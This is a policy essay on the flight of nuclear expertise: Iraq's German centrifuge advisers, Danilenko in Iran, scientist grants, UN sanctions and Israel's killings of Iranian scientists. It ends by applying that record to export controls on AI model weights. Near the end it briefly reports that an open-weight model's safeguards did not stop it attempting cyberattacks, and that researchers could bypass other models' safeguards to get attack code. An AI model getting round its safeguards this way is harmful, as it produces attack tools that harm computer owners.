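By 1991, press reports summarised by acamedia.info had named Busse and Stemmler as Iraq's advisers. That December Hans Blix, head of the IAEA, confirmed to the Los Angeles Times (1991) that Western experts had helped Iraq. In October 1993 Iraq finally gave inspectors a list of its suppliers and technical advisers. The inspectors discussed the centrifuge advice with Iraqi officials the next month and found the officials' account credible, according to the IAEA's *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions 687, 707 and 715* (1994). The account matched what the inspectors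 already knew, but they could not tell from this what Iraq had left out.

Iraq had left out a great deal. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel defected. He was Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and had overseen the centrifuge programme as well as missile and conventional arms production. Iraq then handed over papers hidden on his family's farm, and the nuclear documents came to almost a million pages, according to the United Nations (1995). Iraqi officials also revealed how much Schaab had done, and one said he had assumed Schaab was already in jail.

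The IAEA's *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1996) describes how foreign experts then went through the centrifuge papers to work out how much outside help Iraq had received. In 1998 the agency still considered the extent of that help uncertain, according to FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*. Few investigators will ever have better access, since these were dealing with a defeated government and had both a defector and the right to inspect any site.

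### Schaab's sentence

In 1993 a German court convicted Schaab of illegally exporting rotors, which it treated as a minor offence. When the new evidence led prosecutors to reopen his case, he fled to Brazil, where police arrested him in December 1996. Brazil regards treason as a political crime and need not extradite people for political crimes (acamedia.info), and its Supreme Court freed him in March 1998. He then returned to Germany voluntarily and pleaded guilty.

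In 1999 the court sentenced him to five years in prison but released him because of the time he had already served. It counted each of his 15 months in a Brazilian jail as three because conditions there had been so harsh, which gave him credit for 45 months. German prisoners traditionally serve only two thirds of a sentence, or 40 months in his case. He also had to pay 80,000 marks in fines and fees, the same amount as his share of the Vienna sale.

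The treason charge covered only the drawings Schaab had sold in Vienna. Most of them had the lowest secrecy marking or none, so prosecutors had to argue that the set as a whole deserved a higher one. Iraqi officials told inspectors that they had worked on advanced machines of this kind only in their spare time, according to an IAEA report published by the United Nations (1997). They had reason to play down this work, and Iraq had redesigned some buildings to fit the longer machine. Schaab's practical help was probably at least as useful to the programme as the drawings, but the court counted it against him only in sentencing. Busse and Stemmler had died before the evidence emerged. Prosecutors never charged H+H's managers over centrifuges, although a court had convicted them in 1994 over missiles and conventional arms, according to exportcontrols.info.

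### Vyacheslav Danilenko in Iran

A specialist whose skills have a genuine civilian use is even harder to judge. In November 2011 the IAEA reported "strong indications" that a foreign expert had helped Iran develop a system for setting off high explosives and equipment to monitor the experiments. A member state had told the agency that he had spent much of his career on this technology in his own country's weapons programme (The Iran Primer's *Russian Scientist Helped Nuclear Program*). Albright, Brannan and colleagues identified him as Vyacheslav Danilenko, who had worked for three decades at the Soviet weapons laboratory Chelyabinsk-70 and then in Iran from 1996 to 2002.

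Danilenko's speciality was nanodiamonds, tiny diamonds that form in explosions. He denied being a nuclear scientist, according to The World's *Vyacheslav Danilenko Russian scientist denies helping Iran build bomb* (2016), and told RFE/RL that he understood nothing about nuclear physics. Porter argued in *IAEA's 'Soviet Nuclear Scientist' Never Worked on Weapons* (2011) that Danilenko had only ever worked on nanodiamonds. Gorwitz replied in *Vyacheslav Danilenko background research and proliferation concerns* that the published record also links him to explosive techniques and measurements that Soviet weapon designers needed.

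Danilenko and Gorwitz could both be right, because an explosives expert may know no nuclear physics. The IAEA said it had met the expert, and that he had lectured on explosion physics in Iran while ostensibly helping to set up nanodiamond production. Those lectures could have been useful to both a diamond factory and a weapons team. There is good evidence that Danilenko was in Iran and had relevant skills, but much weaker evidence that he knowingly helped with a weapon. News reports also linked him to a large chamber for testing explosives. He denied any part in it, and a former inspector rejected the IAEA's account of it (Global Issues' *Ex-Inspector Rejects IAEA Iran Bomb Test Chamber Claim* (2011)).

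Whatever help Danilenko gave Iran, it did not result in a weapon. In 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort before the end of 2003 but had not gone beyond studies and acquiring some of the technical skills.

### Two Pakistanis and Osama bin Laden

In August 2001 two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists, Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood and Chaudhry Abdul Majeed, met Osama bin Laden in Afghanistan, where they ran a charity. Mahmood had worked on Pakistan's enrichment project before A.Q. Khan took it over, and later on a reactor for making plutonium. George Tenet, CIA director when the meeting took place, wrote in his 2007 memoir that Mahmood told bin Laden the hardest part of making a bomb was getting the fissile material, and that bin Laden asked what he should do if he already had it.

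Pakistan detained the two men that October and let American investigators question them, but never put them on trial. Neither was a weapon designer, and nobody has found that al-Qaeda had fissile material. They probably could have helped bin Laden much less than the Germans helped Iraq, whose engineers knew what to ask.

Mahmood seems to have acted from religious conviction, so a better salary might not have stopped him. According to exportcontrols.info, states that want nuclear weapons tend to avoid such people because they can be a security risk. A terrorist group has less reason to avoid them.

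### Paying Soviet scientists to stay

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Western governments feared that many more specialists would sell their skills. Robert Gates, then director of the CIA, told Congress in January 1992 that perhaps one or two thousand Soviet specialists could design nuclear weapons. Later that year Russian security officers stopped dozens of missile specialists at a Moscow airport on their way to North Korea.

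The United States, the European Community, Japan and Russia agreed in November 1992 to create the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which began work in 1994. Ukraine, the United States, Canada and Sweden founded a smaller centre in Kyiv, which opened in 1995. The United States initially pledged $25 million for Moscow and $10 million for Kyiv. Former weapons scientists proposed civilian research projects, and the donor governments chose which to pay for. The centres paid the scientists directly and free of tax, which mattered because many institutes were paying wages months late.

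By about 2010 the Moscow centre had committed more than $800 million to projects involving over 70,000 scientists and engineers, or roughly $11,000 per person over sixteen years, including equipment and overheads. Much of the work was part-time, and GAO reported in 2001 that scientists could spend the rest of their time on Russian weapons research. GAO also found that the State Department did not know how many senior weapons scientists there were or where they all worked.

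Surveys suggested that the worry was reasonable. In 1999 Valentin Tikhonov questioned 500 specialists in Russia's closed nuclear cities for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute. More than 60 percent earned less than $50 a month, and 14 percent said they would like to work abroad. Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber reported in *International Security* in 2005 that about a fifth of the 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists they surveyed would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq.

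Ball and Gerber's survey found that scientists with Western grants were less willing to work in countries such as North Korea. The grants may have caused this, but scientists who already preferred to work with the West may also have been more likely to apply for them. Some scientists who said they would work in these countries might never go, since saying yes in a survey is much easier than moving.

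In August 2010 President Dmitry Medvedev decided that Russia would leave the Moscow centre. Russian officials thought it had served its purpose, because the state could by then pay its own scientists. The Moscow office closed in 2015 and the centre moved to Kazakhstan. The Kyiv centre stayed open after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, but in January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from it.

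### Why so few seem to have left

Soviet weapons scientists are not known to have left in large numbers, so the worst forecasts were wrong. But this doesn't prove that the centres kept them from leaving, because most specialists had already stayed through 1992 and 1993, before the centres paid anyone. Many had families, pensions and a sense of loyalty, the security services were watching them, and few foreign governments were hiring.

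It also doesn't prove that little knowledge got out. Iraq got most of its expert help with centrifuges from three people. If three of 1,500 weapon designers (0.2 percent) had done the same, a random survey of 602 would probably include only one of them. Danilenko worked in Iran for about six years, and the public learned of it only in 2011. A specialist can also give advice on short visits or by telephone, without emigrating.

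### The cost of grants and policing

The Moscow centre committed about $50 million a year. For comparison, the US Bureau of Industry and Security had a budget of about $191 million in fiscal 2024 for licensing and policing dual-use exports of every kind. The grants would have cost far less if donors could have identified the people who mattered most. Supporting 2,000 weapon designers at $11,000 each would have cost $22 million in total, but Russia was unlikely to give foreign governments a list of their names.

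Pursuing one suspect costs little by comparison. Germany spent about 100,000 marks (roughly $55,000) trying to extradite Schaab, enough to support five scientists at the Moscow centre's average cost. But he had helped Iraq long before then. Police had a much better chance to stop him in July 1989, before he had made any rotors. Rietz thinks people find it easiest to turn back before they are deeply involved.

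Jobs or grants would probably not have stopped the Germans. Stemmler already had a job, Schaab had his own company, and Busse was retired and trying to keep his son from losing his house. Grants work best for people who would rather stay in their own country but can't live on their pay, as many Russians couldn't in the 1990s. A government depends more on colleagues who are willing to report someone when his motive is a grievance or a family debt. Some of Stemmler's colleagues at MAN knew what he was doing about ten months before the police came.

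## Sanctioning and killing nuclear scientists

German prosecutors could convict Karl Heinz Schaab because he eventually returned to Germany, but no foreign prosecutor can reach a scientist who works on weapons in his own country with his government's protection. Some governments have put such scientists on sanctions lists, which restrict their money and travel. Israel has killed such scientists, secretly at first and openly since June 2025.

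### How a person gets on a UN list, and off it

The UN Security Council can name a person for sanctions in a resolution, or leave the decision to a committee of all fifteen Council members. For Iran this is the 1737 Committee, named after the 2006 resolution that created it. Under the *Guidelines of the Security Council Committee Established Pursuant to UNSC Resolution 1737* (2007), a government proposes a name in writing. As far as it can, it gives the person's date of birth, nationality and passport number, and explains how the person supports Iran's sensitive nuclear work or its missiles for nuclear weapons. The guidelines set no standard of proof, no judge tests the evidence, and the government may ask the committee to keep the evidence confidential. The committee decides by consensus, so any member can block a name.

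National governments can act alone. The US State and Treasury departments list foreigners under a presidential order without first going to court.

An asset freeze stops a listed person from using money or property in any country that enforces it, and stops others there from paying him. CFATF's *Recommendation 7*, which Caribbean governments apply to their banks, requires freezing assets "without delay and without prior notice", since a warning would give the owner time to move them. The person still owns the money, and a government can release some of it for basic expenses such as food and rent after notifying the committee. Under a travel ban, other countries refuse him entry or transit. For Iran, the Council in 2006 only asked governments to be vigilant and report listed people's trips. It banned travel for some people on the list in 2008 and for everyone on it in 2010.

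In July 2024 the UN Security Council (2024) adopted a new procedure for removing names from sanctions lists. The person applies through an official called the Focal Point, or through his own government. The Focal Point spends up to four months collecting information from governments and two months in dialogue with the applicant, and can extend each stage by two months. The Focal Point reports the facts but may not recommend a decision. If no government puts the request to a decision within two more months, it fails, which can be a year after the person applied.

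### The Iranian list from 2006 to 2025

| Date | What happened | People on the list |
|---|---|---|
| December 2006 | Resolution 1737 names 12 | 12 |
| March 2007 | Resolution 1747 adds 15 | 27 |
| March 2008 | Resolution 1803 adds 13 | 40 |
| June 2010 | Resolution 1929 adds one | 41 |
| April 2012 | The committee adds two | 43 |
| January 2016 | The nuclear deal takes effect and 20 come off | 23 |
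| October 2023 | The remaining listings expire | 0 |
| September 2025 | The old list returns | 43 |

About half of the 43 people listed worked in the nuclear programme, judging by their descriptions in the UN Security Council's *The List established and maintained pursuant to Security Council res. 1737 (2006)* (2025). Most of the others were military commanders or missile managers. The committee added only two people, both officers who had helped to export arms.

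Under the 2015 deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work in return for sanctions relief. Most of the 20 people taken off the list in 2016 worked in the declared nuclear programme. For the other 23, the travel ban ended in 2020 and the asset freeze in 2023, though the United States, Britain and the European Union kept sanctions of their own.

The deal's drafters expected that Russia or China might veto any attempt to restore UN sanctions, so they arranged for the sanctions to return automatically 30 days after a party to the deal complained of serious violations, unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany sent their complaint on 28 August 2025 (the UK government's *UK reimposes UN sanctions on Iran*, 2025). A Russian and Chinese draft to delay the return failed in the Council. The sanctions returned on 27 September, with 43 people and 78 organisations on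 the list (Agence Kampuchea Presse's *UN confirms reactivation of sanctions on Iran*). The list included two dead scientists, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh and Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani.

Governments disagree about whether the listings are valid. The Government of Pakistan (2025) wrote all 121 into national law. Afghanistan International's *UN Sanctions On Iran Reimposed After Decade As Snapback Mechanism Takes Effect* reports that Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, called the sanctions illegal, so a listed Iranian may have little trouble visiting Moscow. Russia or China could also block any new name in the committee, so new names have come from national governments. The US State Department's *Supporting Snapback of UN Sanctions on Iran with Additional Sanctions* listed 44 people and organisations. Five of the people had ties to SPND, the defence research organisation that took over from Iran's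 pre-2004 weapons project.

### What a listing costs someone who stays at home

Sanctions have almost no direct effect on an Iranian physicist who is paid in rials and never leaves the country. Being listed need not hurt his career either. Abbasi-Davani was on the UN list when he became head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization in 2011. Mohammad Eslami, whom the Security Council listed in 2008, got the same job in 2021. Hamid-Reza Mohajerani, listed for his work at a uranium conversion plant, received a diplomatic passport in 2014. His government evidently wanted him to be able to travel, though the passport doesn't prove that he did.

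A listing matters more to someone who works with foreigners. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* describes how Ali Bakouei, a physicist, represented Iranian science in Russia, Belarus and Ukraine between 2007 and 2013 and chaired conferences in Minsk. It also repeats a report that he was a senior weapons specialist. A UN travel ban would have hampered him more than most of the people it covered, but he was never listed. Listings also warn foreign suppliers and universities, which often check names before they sell equipment or accept a visitor. There is no good public evidence that a listing has led an Iranian scientist to quit.

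A sanctions list might also help someone choose targets. The United States had already sanctioned seven of the eleven senior scientists whom Israel says it killed in June 2025. But Israel had other sources, including an archive of the weapons project that its agents took from Tehran in 2018. Ali Fouladvand, SPND's head of research, survived an attack in June 2025 and died in an air strike nine months later. The United States didn't list him until four months after the first attack, so his attackers clearly didn't first learn about him from the list.

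### The killings

In December 1944 American intelligence sent Moe Berg, a former baseball catcher, to hear the German physicist Werner Heisenberg lecture in Zurich. Berg carried a pistol and was to shoot Heisenberg if he concluded that Germany was close to a bomb. He correctly decided that it wasn't. *Nuclear scientists as assassination targets* (Tobey, 2012) treats plots like this as signs of desperation in a government that sees no military or diplomatic way to deal with a threat to its existence.

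Two political scientists, Jenna Jordan and Rachel Whitlark, have collected nearly 100 cases since 1944 in which governments captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists to stop a weapons programme. Georgia Tech's *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops*, their summary, says that at least four countries did this to scientists in nine national nuclear programmes. The main killings since 1980 are these:

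| Date | Who died | Role | Basis for the attribution to Israel |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1980 | Yahya El-Mashad | Egyptian engineer in Iraq's reactor programme | Motive and later press accounts |
| January 2010 | Masoud Alimohammadi | Physicist in Iran's former weapons project | Iranian accusation and a confession in custody |
| November 2010 | Majid Shahriari | Nuclear scientist in the same project | Iranian accusation and unnamed officials |
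| July 2011 | Darioush Rezaeinejad | Disputed | Iranian accusation and unnamed officials |
| January 2012 | Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan | Official at the Natanz enrichment plant | Iranian accusation and unnamed officials |
| November 2020 | Mohsen Fakhrizadeh | Head of the weapons project and later of SPND | Iranian accusation and detailed press accounts |
| June 2025 | Eleven senior scientists | Past or current SPND staff | Israel's own statement |
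| February 2026 | Hossein Jabal Amelian and Reza Mozaffari-Nia | Current and former heads of SPND | Israel's own statement |
| March 2026 | Ali Fouladvand | SPND's head of research | Air strike during the US-Israeli war on Iran |

El-Mashad died in a Paris hotel room while France was building a reactor for Iraq. A month later, a car ran over and killed a woman whom the police had questioned. The French police never solved the case, and Israel has never accepted responsibility. The same year, Israeli agents allegedly bombed the home and firm of Mario Fiorelli, an Italian engineer, as a warning to other Europeans who were helping Iraq.

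Men on motorcycles carried out most of the attacks of 2010 to 2012, shooting their victims or attaching bombs to their cars. Abbasi-Davani survived one on the day Shahriari died. Iran executed a man who had confessed on television to killing Alimohammadi, but such confessions are poor evidence. Maziar Ebrahimi, who confessed to taking part in the killings but was later released, said interrogators had tortured him. Israel neither confirmed nor denied involvement. The attribution to Israel rests mainly on its motive and on officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. Warrior Maven's *Did Israel Kill Scientists in an Attempt to Eliminate Iran's Nuclear Program* warns that both Iranian and anonymous Israeli accounts may be calculated.

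Fakhrizadeh died near Tehran when a remotely operated machine gun fired on his car. In 2021 Yossi Cohen, who had just retired as head of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, said that Fakhrizadeh had been a target for years, though he did not admit the killing. Most analysts accept that Israel killed him.

On the first night of a twelve-day war in June 2025, Israel struck nine scientists in their homes at almost the same time so that none could go into hiding, and it soon announced the killings. The Institute for Science and International Security counted 19 dead whom Israel or Iranian media had called scientists, but found no public evidence that the eight missing from Israel's list had worked for SPND. One of the eight, an expert in artificial intelligence, may have died only because a building across the street exploded. The strikes also killed many of the scientists' relatives,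 including Fouladvand's wife.

Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Israel's military, the IDF (2026), announced the deaths of Jabal Amelian and Mozaffari-Nia that day. Fouladvand died with members of his family on 28 March, and Iranian media called him "an ordinary citizen", according to Iran International's *Research chief of Iran suspected nuclear weapons program killed in airstrikes* (2026). Some victims were much less prominent. Salem and Shalev, in *Before winding down the war*, describe the funeral of Mohammad Reza Kia, about whom they found little beyond a few research papers and a spell as a doctoral candidate in nuclear engineering.

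Other deaths have prompted accusations without evidence. When Ali Ehsanian, an Iranian AI researcher, died in Nice in 2026, Iranian state television blamed Israel before the circumstances were public (Ben Ari, 2026, *Mystery surrounds the death in France of Iran's 'AI pionener' amid claims*). Grey Dynamics' *Dead and Missing U.S. Scientists* examined a similar theory about American scientists and found that the facts of individual cases did not support it.

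### Whether the knowledge died with them

The case that killing scientists works is strongest for Israel's June 2025 killings. Garner, in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *We'll Go No More Enriching*, writes that Israeli intelligence thought fewer than forty people knew how to assemble all the parts of a weapon. The eleven scientists on Israel's list had an average age of 60. At least nine had worked on the pre-2004 weapons project, and six had been senior managers at SPND. The group included specialists in explosives, computer simulation, measurement and foreign purchasing. If much of their skill was tacit, a successor could not learn it all from files.

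Garner also says that, as far as anyone knows, none of their knowledge survived in writing, which is hard to believe. Minutes from 2003 show two project leaders, Mohammad Mahdi Tehranchi and Alimohammadi, urging colleagues to document all their work. Israeli agents took tens of thousands of pages in 2018, and Israel destroyed another copy of the archive in Tehran in June 2025. Nobody outside Iran can know whether there was a third copy, and the Swiss government couldn't keep track of the Khan network's files in its own offices. But the archive mostly covers work before 2004, and more recent work may have fewer written records because scientists who fear spies have reason to write less down.

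The scientists had also spent years training others. Ten of the eleven held university posts, and Tehranchi alone had supervised dozens of theses. But physics graduates still need experience to design weapons. The American designers whom MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed thought a newcomer needed about five years to become useful. If SPND had younger staff who had worked beside these men for that long, the killings may have set Iran back only months. If not, they may have set it back years, though a simple weapon would require less experience than the refined American ones. Men of 60 would soon have retired anyway, so Iran had a reason to prepare successors to those killed, but their younger colleagues had never taken part in a full weapons project.

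Managers may be harder to replace than specialists, because few people know how the separate parts of a secret project fit together. A memo from 2000 suggests that Iran was already short of managers, since a committee thought Abbasi-Davani had taken on too much and needed to hand over some of his duties. Wellerstein, on his blog Restricted Data, argues that the Manhattan Project would probably not have had a bomb by August 1945 if Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence had been killed in 1943 or 1944. He thinks a very advanced programme could cope with such losses better, but was unsure whether Iran's was that advanced. However, a delay of only a few months would have made the Manhattan Project miss that date, and a state with no deadline can wait for new managers to learn the job. SPND carried on under other leaders after Fakhrizadeh died.

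### Fear, secrecy and resolve

Killing a few scientists might also frighten the rest. In June 2025 Israel warned a much larger group that they would die if they worked on nuclear weapons, and offered rewards to informants. Threats seem to work best on foreigners, who can go home. In the 1960s German engineers left Egypt's rocket programme after Israeli letter bombs and threats, though West Germany was also offering them jobs. Iranians have less choice. Hecker and Milani point out in *Stop killing Iranian nuclear scientists* that Iran's own government has long intimidated and imprisoned its scientists, so refusing to work may be dangerous too.

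A threatened programme must also spend effort protecting its people. The Annapurna Express article *Iran sends its top nuclear scientists into hiding* reports that after the June war Iran moved more than 15 leading scientists to secure locations, days after executing Roozbeh Vadi, whom it accused of helping Israel find his colleagues. Scientists who live in separate safe houses and suspect one another will probably work more slowly.

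Killing scientists can also make the others harder for inspectors to find. Tobey warned in 2012 that assassinations would make a covert programme more difficult to monitor. The evidence for this is mixed, because Iran had refused to let the IAEA interview Fakhrizadeh long before anyone attacked its scientists, but the killings gave it a much better excuse for hiding others. Jordan and Whitlark add that a dead scientist can become a martyr and rally support for the programme. Iran has tried to use the dead in this way. In October 2026, Press TV's *National Elites Day* (2026) honoured the scientists killed in both wars.

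The clearest case of a hardened response came after Fakhrizadeh's death. Within days, Iran's parliament passed a law requiring the government to enrich uranium to 20 percent, which it began doing in January 2021. But a draft of the law already existed, mainly to pressure the United States, which had left the nuclear deal and restored its own sanctions. The killing probably sped up the law's passage and may not have changed much else.

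### Enrichment and official estimates

Iran's uranium enrichment grew throughout the period of the killings. According to the IAEA, Iran had made about 2,100 kilograms of low-enriched uranium (weighed as uranium hexafluoride gas) by early 2010 and about 5,500 by early 2012. It had no uranium enriched to 60 percent when Fakhrizadeh died, but had about 440 kilograms by 13 June 2025.

These figures show that the killings did not stop enrichment or scare away the people who ran the centrifuges. They are much weaker evidence about the effect on weapon design, the field of most of the victims. Only Ahmadi Roshan worked at an enrichment plant, and thousands of others knew how to do that work. American intelligence agencies believed that Iran had halted its weapons project in 2003. If so, there was little active weapons work for the earlier killings to slow. They could only have lengthened the time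 Iran would need if it decided to start again, which nobody can observe directly.

Officials' numerical estimates of the delay cover the bombing as well as the killings. Days into the June 2025 war, Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, said that Israel had delayed an Iranian bomb by at least two or three years. In July the Pentagon put the delay at one to two years. Joshua Zarka, Israel's ambassador to France, told the Associated Press that losing the whole group of scientists had set the programme back by "quite a number of years", but he was defending the policy and gave no calculation.

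Later estimates don't suggest that Iran lost the ability to build a weapon. In April 2026, after both wars, the political scientist Nicole Grajewski told Salem and Shalev that Iran could theoretically build a simple bomb within one to two years if the fighting stopped. In June 2025, CNN had reported an American intelligence view that Iran was up to three years from being able to build and deliver a weapon. A deliverable warhead is harder to make than a simple bomb, so comparing the two figures can't show whether the killings made any difference. Garner thinks the killings did great damage but would hinder a crude weapon least.

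### Why the effect is hard to isolate

Iran's enemies usually combined killings with sabotage or bombing. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, was wrecking centrifuges at Natanz around the time of the 2010 attacks. Another act of sabotage hit Natanz in April 2021, five months after Fakhrizadeh's death, and Iran announced enrichment to 60 percent two days later. In 2025 and 2026, Israel killed scientists while it and the United States bombed the places where scientists worked.

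The delays from destroying laboratories and killing specialists may overlap. Suppose Iran needs 24 months to rebuild its laboratories and 18 months to train new specialists. If it can do both at once, it loses 24 months, and the killings added no delay. If trainees can't start until the laboratories are ready, it loses 42 months, 18 of them because of the killings. An outsider who sees only the total delay can't tell how much of it each attack caused.

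Comparing countries doesn't reliably show whether killing scientists delays a nuclear programme either. Governments are most likely to attack programmes they think are close to success. If those programmes advance faster than others, the attacks will look useless even when they caused some delay. If a programme fails, the scientists' deaths may not have been the cause. El-Mashad was killed in 1980, and Israel bombed Iraq's French reactor in 1981. Iraq then pursued enrichment in secret and still had no bomb a decade later.

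Researchers so far are mostly sceptical that killing nuclear scientists works. Jordan and Whitlark conclude that killing individuals may delay a programme but is unlikely to end it, and could make a government want the bomb more. Horschig's study of preventive attacks between 1942 and 2023 found that assassination was the most common forcible method. Frequent use is weak evidence that it works, however. These studies predate most of the evidence about the 2025 and 2026 campaigns, which removed far more senior people at once than any earlier campaign.

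### Whether a weapons scientist is a civilian

In an armed conflict, soldiers may attack enemy soldiers, including those who are off duty. They may attack civilians only while those civilians take a direct part in the fighting. Israel has not ratified the treaty that contains this rule, but its Supreme Court accepted in 2006 that the rule binds Israel.

In its 2009 guidance, the International Committee of the Red Cross concluded that designing a weapon does not normally count as direct participation in hostilities, because someone else must still build the weapon and decide to use it. Some of the experts it consulted wanted an exception for people whose knowledge might decide a war, such as the nuclear scientists of the Second World War. That exception would support Israel's argument, but it applies less well to Iran's scientists, because in June 2025 Iran had no nuclear weapon and, according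 to American intelligence, had not decided to build one.

Some of the dead may not have been civilians. FDD (2025), a Washington research institute that favours a hard line on Iran, described Mansour Asgari as a member of Iran's armed forces. If he was, Israel could lawfully have attacked him during the war unless it expected the harm to his family and neighbours to be excessive compared with the military advantage. That comparison depends on how much a scientist's death delays a programme, which nobody can measure well. A university professor who only advised SPND would have a much stronger claim to protection.

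The killings before 2025 are harder to defend legally, because most took place outside open war. In peacetime, human rights law allows officials to kill only to stop an imminent threat to life, and a physicist whose work might contribute to a weapon years later doesn't pose one.

Defenders of the killings argue mainly that a nuclear attack could kill hundreds of thousands of people, and that a person who knowingly helps to prepare one shares some responsibility for it. Before 2025 they could also say that killing a few scientists was better than a war, but that argument weakened once the killings became part of a war. The defence also requires good evidence that killing scientists makes a bomb less likely, and the evidence is poor.

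Hecker and Milani consider all such threats morally indefensible. They also make the practical point that the world needs these experts' cooperation to reduce nuclear dangers. A journalist reported in 2014 that the United States had pressed Israel to stop the assassinations because they threatened the talks with Iran.

Another difficulty is that the victims get no trial and a mistake in choosing them cannot be undone, whereas a committee can take a name off a sanctions list. The risk of mistakes grows as the targets become more junior. An Israeli security source told Salem and Shalev that the targets in 2026 included libraries, laboratories and "the ranks that could replace them". The last group could include almost any graduate student in nuclear engineering. In April 2026 almost 1,400 people, including two Nobel laureates, signed a letter condemning the attacks on Iranian academic institutions,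 according to Banks (2026), in *Researchers express 'grave concern' over attacks on Iranian institutions and science*.

Garner accepts that hostile states will eventually use the precedent against American and Israeli scientists, but treats this as a future harm that doesn't affect what to do now. A government deciding whether to kill the next scientist should weigh that harm, since American and Israeli weapon designers and their families could also be attacked at home.

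## Applying the record to AI model weights and algorithms

The developer of an advanced AI model has two kinds of secrets. One is the model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers set during training that determine its answers. The other is the know-how behind them, including algorithms, data preparation and training methods. Since January 2025, the United States and China have both proposed export controls on some of these secrets, using legal terms first written for machines and drawings.

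### What a thief gets

Like a weapon design, model weights are a file that costs a great deal to produce and very little to copy. But a weapon design still has to be built, and the physicists in the Nth Country Experiment would have needed plutonium and a factory to build theirs, while weights work as soon as someone loads them onto enough suitable chips.

That number can be small. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they fit on an ordinary hard drive. Running the model takes at least 20 AI chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each, because the chips must hold all the weights in memory. Serving millions of customers would take many more. Training a model of this size takes thousands of chips, and a thief who steals the weights skips that step, which is by far the most expensive.

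*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares an AI chip to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant, but finds no obvious nuclear parallel to the release of weights. Someone with published nuclear science still lacks the nuclear material, whereas someone with weights and moderate expertise can skip the computing needed for training. Enriched uranium may be the closest comparison, because the expensive work is already done. Unlike weights, however, uranium can't be copied, and inspectors can measure how much there is.

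Weights also lose their commercial value faster than centrifuge designs do. Urenco's designs from the 1970s were still useful decades later, while a year-old AI model may be no better than one that a rival gives away. The older model may still be dangerous, though, if it can break into poorly protected computers.

Training methods, like manufacturing knowledge, depend partly on judgement. Researchers must guess which results from small experiments will hold at a larger scale, and work out why a training run has failed. But much of a method is code, which works the same way for whoever runs it. Small trials give quick results, as centrifuge tests do. The largest training runs are more like nuclear tests, because they cost too much to repeat often.

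The weights may also supply some of the missing skill. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that someone with unmonitored chips and the weights of a capable enough model could automate forbidden research. A stolen model might increasingly do the kind of work for which someone with a stolen centrifuge drawing still needed an engineer.

### People and published models

An AI researcher who changes jobs can take along knowledge of what worked and what failed, as A.Q. Khan did. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and released their first Claude model two years later. Their skill only partly explains this, because they had also raised a lot of money for chips. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some of its rivals' researchers more than $100 million each, which suggests that it could not get everything it wanted from their publications.

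These moves were legal. Centrifuge engineers worked under state secrecy rules, but most AI researchers work for private companies and are bound mainly by contracts and trade secret law. A deemed export rule would not affect an American who moves from one American laboratory to another.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) argues that the movement of experts can make controls largely ineffective over time. It cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in 2025 alone. Together, these figures imply that the inflow in 2024 was still about 55 percent of its 2017 level. The figures count arrivals, so they don't show how many researchers left or what knowledge they took.

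Publishing a model's weights, like putting nuclear information in the public domain, is irreversible. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam 2026) points out that developers lose control once the weights are out. But an open-weight model can do work that a textbook leaves to the reader. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. An open-weight model may also reveal less than a textbook about how to make another model, since the developer can keep the data and training method secret. Exempting published weights as public information can therefore spread a capability without spreading much understanding.

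### The American control on weights

In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration placed export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, meaning those whose developers do not publish the weights. The controls applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or basic arithmetic steps.

Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the rule exempted open-weight models. It also exempted closed models trained with less computing power than it would take to match the best open model, so the control would have covered fewer models as open ones improved. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* also told cloud companies to ask certain foreign customers whether they planned to export any controlled model the companies helped them train.

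Treating model weights as technology meant that a foreign researcher who opened the file in California would receive a deemed export. The rule made an exception for permanent employees, so laboratories did not have to shut out their own foreign staff. But the exception left much of the screening to employers, and Khan's case shows how an employer can fail at that.

In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, whose main obligations had not yet taken effect. It formally removed the weight control in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). There is therefore no record by which to judge the control's effectiveness.

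Its threshold would probably have become outdated quickly. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reported that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high. The rule as written would have missed those models, and outsiders would have had trouble noticing. A threshold based on what a model can do would stay useful longer but be harder to apply, because evaluators can't yet establish an upper limit on a model's abilities.

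### Whether using a model is an export

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), officials had reportedly heard that researchers could bypass the safeguards and obtain working attack code. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it turned the models off for everyone. Unlike a reactor consultant, who can name her client when she applies for a licence, a company that sells access over the internet may not know a user's nationality.

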